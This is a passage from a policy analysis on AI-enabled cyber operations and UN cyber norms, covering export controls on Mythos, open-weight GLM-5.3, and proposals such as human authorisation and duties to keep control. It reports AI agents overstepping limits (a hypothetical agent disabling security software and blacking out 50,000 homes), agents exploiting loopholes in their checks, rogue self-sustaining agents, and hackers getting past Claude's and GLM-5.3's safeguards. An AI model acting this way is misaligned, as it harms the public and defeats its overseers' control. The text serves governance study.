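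Independent evidence supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, mainly on tests of building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws, because Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and more searching finds more flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

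Two months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

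According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government did not base this decision on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Officials therefore limited a capability without using the scores that were available. A ban on a named model, like the 1987 missile ban, doesn't require a unit of measurement, but it does require a reason that other people can examine. Transformer's main complaint was that the decision was arbitrary.

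Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted, a decision that Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes to pressure from the administration. In August the government completed a voluntary framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Computing power is a convenient proxy for capability because officials can measure it before training begins, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls it only a screen, since further training that uses little computing power can change what a model does without crossing the threshold.

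### What these limits can reach

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can record what customers do with it, refuse some requests and cut off anyone who abuses it. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to do in June. No outsider has this control over a program on a foreign intelligence agency's computer. Companies must also obey the law of the country they operate in, but no authority can order a state to hand over its exploits.

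An AI model is also easier to inspect, because it keeps its skill after testers have examined it, whereas state B would lose its access to the grid by revealing that access. In their joint tests of July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI ran American companies' models with the safeguards switched off to see the most the models could do.

However, these limits restrict a different group of people. An export control keeps a model from foreigners but doesn't stop the exporting country's own agencies from using it. A developer's decision about general release governs only what the public gets. Both are closest to the Wassenaar Arrangement's transfer rules and to norm (i) on the spread of malicious tools. Neither requires a government to give up anything it already has.

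### Downloadable models

Less than five months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a downloadable model came close to matching it at hacking. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this short delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for such work.

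Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in the comparison. UK AISI describes a broader problem that does not depend on Anthropic's figures. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove any remaining safeguards.

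American rules do little about this. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework leaves out open models and relies on cooperation from developers, which Washington cannot expect from Chinese companies. In October the best closed models still scored 171 on Epoch's index, compared with 160 for GLM-5.3, so Uren (2026) went too far in concluding in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that arguing over access to Mythos was already pointless. A limit on closed models can keep the strongest abilities from most people for some months, until open models reach the same level.

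Downloadable models are also the easiest to inspect, so publishing a model's weights makes a limit easier to verify, though almost impossible to enforce. Anthropic, CAISI and Irregular all published tests of GLM-5.3, and repeating them doesn't require Z.ai's continuing permission. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and the way it was hosted restricted which tests they could run.

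The months of delay are still useful if defenders repair their software and get the repairs to users in that time. GLM-5.3 built the Firefox exploits by working from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

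## Conduct rules for operations run by AI

None of the eleven UN norms names a technology, so if a state uses an AI agent to black out a city, other governments can judge the attack by the same four conditions in norm (f) that apply when its hackers type every command. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. According to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), the model in most agents makes a plan, chooses a tool such as a web browser, uses it, checks the result and decides what to do next. An agent can repeat these steps dozens of times before a person steps in.

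An AI agent is legally a tool, so the state that sends it is responsible for the operation. The evidence of harm is also the same, because a power company counts the customers without electricity whether a person or a program opened the circuit breakers. Poland and its allies blamed Russia for the December 2025 attack on Poland even though a language model had probably written one of the wipers used in it.

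The wording of the norms fits less well when an agent exceeds its operators' instructions, or when a criminal runs a downloaded model in a country without the government's knowledge. Attacks are also harder to attribute when hackers from many countries use the same model.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its AI model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, and disclosed the campaign two months later. The targets were Western and included technology and finance companies, governments and critical infrastructure, according to Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon in *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Anthropic had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

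The hackers got past Claude's safeguards and had it do an estimated 80–90% of the work. According to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), the figure refers to tactical operations, meaning the individual steps of an intrusion. People still directed the campaign, and the figure does not mean that the model made most of the important decisions.

If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that the AI did in a few days what would have taken skilled people months. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, describes the operation as apparently the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets outside a test. It also notes that outsiders don't know what effect the operation had.

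The campaign touches several norms, but mostly at the edges.

| Norm | How the campaign bears on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Weigh the evidence | The public accusation rests on one company's assessment | Applies to any government that repeats the accusation |
| (c) Territory | The hackers worked through an American company's model | If the servers were in the United States, it should act once it knows |
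| (e) Human rights online | The hackers copied data | Possibly engaged, depending on whose data it was |
| (f) Critical infrastructure | Some targets were critical, but there was no known damage or loss of service | Outside the norm |
| (i) Malicious tools | The main tool was a general-purpose AI model | Hard to apply, because the model has many ordinary uses |

Automation hardly affects these answers. A team that copied the same files by hand would not have breached norm (f) either, just as the Volt Typhoon hackers did not. The norms apply to operations one at a time, and none of them limits how many a state may run. A state that uses AI agents to spy on 300 organisations instead of 30 becomes a much bigger problem for its victims but still does not breach norm (f).

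State responsibility is also less certain than in the best-documented cases, because the accusation comes from one company and not from several governments.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose an intelligence agency tells an AI agent to copy a power company's engineering plans without interrupting the power supply. The company's security software blocks the agent, so the agent shuts down the computer that runs the software. That computer also controls a substation, and 50,000 homes lose power.

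The agency's government conducted the operation, and it can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the agent disobeyed. International law already holds states responsible for officials who exceed their orders, and a state should not be better off for having used software. But responsibility for an operation doesn't settle whether the state "intentionally" damaged anything. The answer depends on what the operators wanted and knew:

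- If they ordered the blackout, the damage was intentional.
- If they forbade disruption and had good reason to expect the agent to obey, they did not intend the damage. The operation then breaches norm (f) only if the words "otherwise impairs" cover unintended harm, which the text leaves open.
- If they set a goal and knew that the agent sometimes breaks things to reach one, they were reckless, and norm (f) does not mention recklessness.

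The last case is likely to be common. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that training agents to pursue goals also makes them indifferent to how they achieve those goals. They cite work by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, in which agents exploited loopholes in the rules and checks around them. Agents also acted against real people during a routine test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. A government that knows about these results can hardly claim surprise when its own agent does damage.

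Cyber operations went out of control long before AI agents existed. Rosen and Kraprayoon point out that NotPetya paralysed companies in Russia, which its makers presumably never meant to harm. NotPetya could do only what its makers had written into it, but an agent can choose an action that nobody programmed. Engineers who recover an agent's code therefore learn less about what it might have done next.

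Investigators may learn more about an operator's intent from an AI agent than from ordinary malware. People usually instruct agents in ordinary language, so an investigator who recovers the instructions may be able to read the order itself, and malware rarely contains anything so clear. But an operator who expects the instructions to be recovered can include "do not interrupt the supply" and then set a goal that the agent cannot reach without interrupting it.

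States could close this gap without rewriting the norm. The 2021 guidance on norm (f) already recommends national oversight of operations that may affect infrastructure. States could add to that guidance that damage to infrastructure counts as intentional when a state releases an agent knowing that it may well cause it.

### A criminal with a downloaded model

The word "knowingly" in norm (c) creates a similar difficulty. Suppose a criminal in country A downloads an open-weight model, runs it on computers rented in country B and uses it to lock the files of hospitals in country C. Neither A's government nor B's knows about the attack. Downloading a model is usually legal, and under the 2021 guidance governments are not expected to monitor everything on their networks.

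C can notify A and B so that they know, but agents may act too quickly for this to help. The guidance asks a state to take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act, but if work that used to take months now takes days, an attack on one hospital may be over before an official in A has read the message. Closing the rented account or arresting the criminal would still prevent the next attack. The UN's directory of contacts would help more if its regular tests checked whether a government could get a server disconnected within an hour, as well as whether somebody answers.

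The model's developer may be in a fourth country, D. D's government knows that somebody will probably misuse a capable model, but not who or against whom. If "knowingly" covered such general knowledge, D would share responsibility for every attack that used the model. The United States and China, where most leading developers are based, would be unlikely to accept that. It makes more sense to require knowledge of a particular attack.

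A developer that runs its model on its own servers may see an attack while it is happening, as Anthropic did, but its government may not know about it. A government could therefore comply with norm (c) by remaining ignorant, unless its companies have to report such attacks.

### Attribution when many actors use one model

Matching an attacker's tools to those of a known group helps identify the attacker only while the tools are unusual. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that hackers from state X carried out an attack. They then find that the attacker used a tool that X's hackers use in 90% of their attacks and everyone else uses in 1%. The probability that X was responsible rises to 99%. If everyone else uses the tool in 60% of their attacks, the probability rises only to 60%.

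Hackers working for different states use the same popular AI models. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Google saw state-sponsored hackers from China, Iran and North Korea misusing its model Gemini. Russian government-backed hackers attacked Ukrainian targets with a data-collecting program that sent requests to an open model hosted by an American company. If similar models write code for all of them, investigators will learn little from the code's style about who ordered it. Csernatoni and Pawlak also warn that machines may generate false signals, which could lead investigators to the wrong country.

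Other evidence remains, such as the servers and hijacked routers that the Polish investigators relied on. An attacker still needs these when an AI agent does the work. Closed models can make attribution easier, because the developer keeps records of its customers and their requests. Few victims of ordinary hacking have comparable records.

This gives a small number of companies, many of them American, an important role in deciding who is blamed for an attack. A government that distrusts the United States has an easy reason to dismiss their evidence, and a country without such companies has to ask for their help. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no records with the developer.

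Some researchers propose giving agents cryptographic identities and keeping logs of their actions that others can audit. These measures would help sort out accidents among honest users. Attackers would presumably leave their agents unmarked, so an identity scheme could at best make unmarked agents look suspicious.

### What governments have said

In the UN report of July 2025, states noted that AI was expanding opportunities for development. They also saw a need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. That passage concerns protecting AI from attack and sets no rule for states that use AI to attack others.

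A year later, at the first plenary of the Global Mechanism, AI was one of the main subjects in the debate on threats. UNIDIR reports that delegates, including those from France, Japan and Brazil, described it as a force multiplier that automates the search for software flaws, speeds up attacks, produces convincing phishing messages in bulk and lets groups with few resources do more. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of 21 July, Interpol told delegates that AI was "supercharging" the criminal supply chain. The International Committee of the Red Cross was worried about indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation as states and armed groups built AI into their operations.

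Governments described the danger much more readily than they proposed rules for it. Pakistan came closest, calling for "regulatory guardrails" on offensive cyber capabilities, which would limit what states can do, and for a clear commitment that health care, energy and water are off limits in peace and in war. Such a commitment would cover an attack by an AI agent without mentioning AI. It would also be stricter than norm (f), which permits operations that international law allows.

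The long-running disagreement about new rules also shaped the discussion of AI. Tonga, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, said the priority was to carry out the eleven existing norms in full. Armenia thought states could add voluntary norms over time. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

The first of the Mechanism's thematic groups will discuss emerging threats and the effects of technological developments on critical infrastructure when the groups meet on 7–11 December 2026. AI is not in the title but fits the subject, and in July the African Union asked the group to make it a priority. On 16 November the chair sent governments guiding questions and a pool of experts for the meeting.

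Some states do not want the groups to repeat work on AI that other UN bodies are doing. The digital rights organisation Access Now supports them in its *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT security*, but wants the Mechanism to recognise that AI tools themselves have serious security flaws. According to UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits*, rules for AI in cyber operations also do not fit clearly into any of the framework's five pillars. Several forums could therefore each have a reason to leave a proposal on AI agents to another.

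One of those forums deals with military AI. Governments held their first informal UN exchanges on the subject in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests they could lead to a more permanent forum, although the great powers are reluctant to write norms together. In September, UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) examined which lessons from the cyber norms could apply to those talks, particularly on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

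Contacts and confidence-building measures should transfer most easily to operations run by AI, since officials can warn each other about a malfunctioning drone much as they do about a computer virus. Accountability is harder to carry over. Engineers can often recover the attacker's tools after a cyberattack, but the crater left by an air strike doesn't show whether a person or an AI system chose the target.

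REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), a text from a series of state-led summits on military AI, lists miscalculation, bias and "loss of control or escalation" among the risks. It covers military AI in general, so it does not specify what a state should do about an AI agent loose in another country's network.

### Five proposals

Researchers and governments have suggested several kinds of rule that could fill the gap. The table compares them by whether outsiders could see a breach and trace it, whom the rule would bind, and whether the rule requires measuring capability.

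| Proposal | Can outsiders see a breach? | Can they attribute it? | Whom does it bind? | Does it need a capability measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China ban on autonomous attacks on infrastructure | They can see the damage, but usually not the autonomy | As with other attacks, or with more difficulty | Two states | No, but it needs a definition of "autonomous" |
| Human authorisation | Rarely | Only after tracing the operation itself | States that accept it | No |
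| Duty to keep control of agents | Often, if an agent spreads or will not stop | Sometimes, from recovered code and servers | States and those who work for them | No |
| Counter-proliferation | Some sales, but few copies | Sometimes, if there is a known seller | Suppliers and their governments | Usually, to decide which agents it covers |
| Duties on developers | Regulators can, if they have access | Yes, when the developer is known | Companies within a government's reach | Only if the duty begins at a set level of capability |

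### A ban between the United States and China

The first proposal comes from an article by Rosen and Kraprayoon. *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, Lara Translate's online summary of the article, describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China to ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, along with rules for reporting major incidents and shared tools for managing crises.

If an American city lost power, investigators could measure the blackout and might trace it to China. But to prove that China had broken a rule requiring human approval for each attack, they would also have to show that no Chinese officer had approved this attack, and Beijing would only have to claim that an officer had. A ban on all attacks on infrastructure, like the peacetime ban the two countries discussed under President Obama, would avoid this dispute.

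The narrower ban has a political advantage, because each government could keep its plans for wartime attacks as long as people stayed in charge of them. It also addresses a danger that a general ban might miss. If an agent inside a foreign power grid causes a blackout without orders during a crisis, the other side may mistake it for the start of a war. Reporting rules would address that danger directly, since a quick warning that an agent had gone wrong could stop the victim from retaliating.

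American policy makes even the narrow ban difficult. In *When AI runs the operations*, Kraprayoon and Ee quote the March 2026 cyber strategy, in which the White House promises to adopt agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". In the version on Just Security, they add that fully autonomous operations would be extraordinarily valuable to states. The ban would also cover only two governments. According to the summary, criminals would ignore it, so the real defence will have to come from cooperation and quick responses.

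### Is human authorisation as hard to verify as an arsenal?

A rule of human authorisation would require a person to approve an operation, or certain parts of it. The idea has support outside cyber policy. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a review by Germany's internet registry, reports that a key demand at a UN meeting on AI in July was that humans make the final decisions in critical areas, including military uses. The United States rejects that UN process.

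One objection to the approval rule is that, although it is called a conduct norm, it is as hard to check as a limit on the number of exploits a state holds. Approval happens inside a secret agency, the victim's computers receive the same commands whether or not an officer approved them, and a government can write an approval afterwards.

How far that is true depends on what the person has to approve. If one approval can cover a whole campaign, outsiders have almost no way to detect a breach. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed would probably have complied, because people directed it.

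If a rule requires a person to approve every action, the victim's records can show that it was broken. Someone who spends ten seconds on each approval can give 360 an hour, so if the records show 4,000 actions in an hour, the attackers would have needed at least 12 people approving commands without a break. Real operations may have far fewer people. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agents, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. That is about 88 agents per person, which would leave a supervisor about 40 seconds an hour for each.

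No military would accept a rule that required human approval for every step, because its agents would constantly have to wait for people. A more realistic rule would require approval only for steps that could damage something or interrupt a service. There would be too few of these steps for their number to show whether a person had approved them, but the agent's design might. An agent needs a way to contact its operators to ask for approval. If engineers find an agent that could shut down turbines inside a network with no outside connection, and its code shows no way of receiving orders, nobody could have approved a shutdown at the time. The accused government could still say that it had approved the shutdown in advance.

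This evidence is on the victim's machines, not the attacker's, and it concerns one operation that somebody has already found and traced. There is no similar evidence for limits on arsenals. It is therefore sometimes possible to show that the rule was broken, though a government that obeyed it could not prove that it had without opening secret files.

Defenders can spot the traffic between an agent and its operators, so an agent that decides alone is harder to detect. Governments would therefore be tempted to break the rule in the operations they most want to hide.

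Written approval is more useful inside a country than between countries. DENIC reports that in August 2026 President Trump authorised vetted American companies to carry out offensive operations against foreign criminal groups, but only with prior written approval from the government. This requirement creates a document that legislators or courts could later ask to see, and makes it harder for an official to blame a contractor. Foreign governments have no such access, so they would have to rely on the country's own institutions to enforce the rule.

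The difficulty of verification matters less if a state is responsible for whatever its agent does. A rule could treat every attack by a state's agent as authorised, whatever is in the files. Investigators would then have to establish only what damage was done and which state was behind it, as they do now. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, makes a related recommendation that the United States promote global norms on liability for automated cyber operations.

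### Keeping control

A duty to keep control would concern how a state builds and releases an agent. It could, for example, require states to confine their agents to named networks, give them an expiry date, stop them from copying themselves elsewhere and keep a reliable way to shut them down. The proposal resembles the "technical norms" against uncontrolled spread that Brent suggested for ordinary malware, and Interface's red flag for loss of control.

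Outsiders could see the worst breaches of this duty without knowing what anybody intended, for example if an agent turned up in countries that have nothing to do with the dispute, or kept working after its government had promised to stop it. Engineers can also look for limits in the recovered code, although part of the agent's behaviour comes from a model that may run on a computer they cannot reach. If an agent had no off switch but otherwise behaved as it should, outsiders would not notice the breach until something went wrong.

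Attribution would be hardest in the most serious case, a "rogue" agent that sustains itself without any operator. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* calls this risk more speculative than misuse by people but warns that such agents could be extremely difficult to detect and counter. If an agent had cut its links to whoever released it, investigators would have little evidence to trace, and the government that lost control of it might be the only one that knew where it came from.

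A duty to warn other states would therefore be a useful addition. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. A government would find it harder to warn others about a lost AI agent, because it would have to admit to a secret operation. States might agree in advance that a prompt warning would count in the sender's favour when the victim chose its response.

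### Limiting the spread of military agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that autonomous cyberweapons create a credible path to catastrophe. They propose political measures, including efforts against proliferation, together with AI for defence and "analogue" resilience, the ability to keep services running without computers.

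A rule against proliferation limits capabilities, so it has the usual problems of such limits. Governments would have to define which agents it covers, even though the main component may be a general-purpose model that anyone can download. Export officials could still control the more specialised parts, such as software made for industrial equipment, and watch for companies that sell complete systems. But if a state passed an agent to an ally through its intelligence services, there would be no licence or invoice for officials to find.

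The other two measures require neither an adversary's agreement nor proof of who attacked. Closing circuit breakers by hand, as engineers did in Ukraine in 2015, works just as well when an AI agent runs the attack, if the power company still has enough staff and its manual switches. This measure fits norm (g), on protecting one's own infrastructure, although it is not a rule of conduct towards other states.

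### Duties on developers

Rules could require developers to take reasonable care to prevent misuse, keep records and report attacks they detect. *Tipping the Scales* recommends that the United States clarify the rules on reasonable care and liability for cyber harm from advanced AI. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* proposes voluntary guidelines for companies that supply armed forces, and notes that these companies' choices about design, testing and maintenance affect the risk of harm.

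These duties are the easiest of the five to enforce, because a developer usually has a name, an address and assets. A reporting duty also does not require measuring capability, since the company would report attacks it had seen rather than score its model. These reports would give governments the knowledge that norm (c) depends on. But a court in the victim's country may have no jurisdiction over a foreign developer, and a reporting duty achieves little for models that anyone can download.

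Duties on developers also do little to restrain the governments that regulate them. In February 2026 the American defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Anthropic's model Claude. The company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous lethal targeting without human oversight. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave a contract to OpenAI within hours. They conclude that Europe cannot rely on a developer's commitments when the developer's government may press it to relax them.
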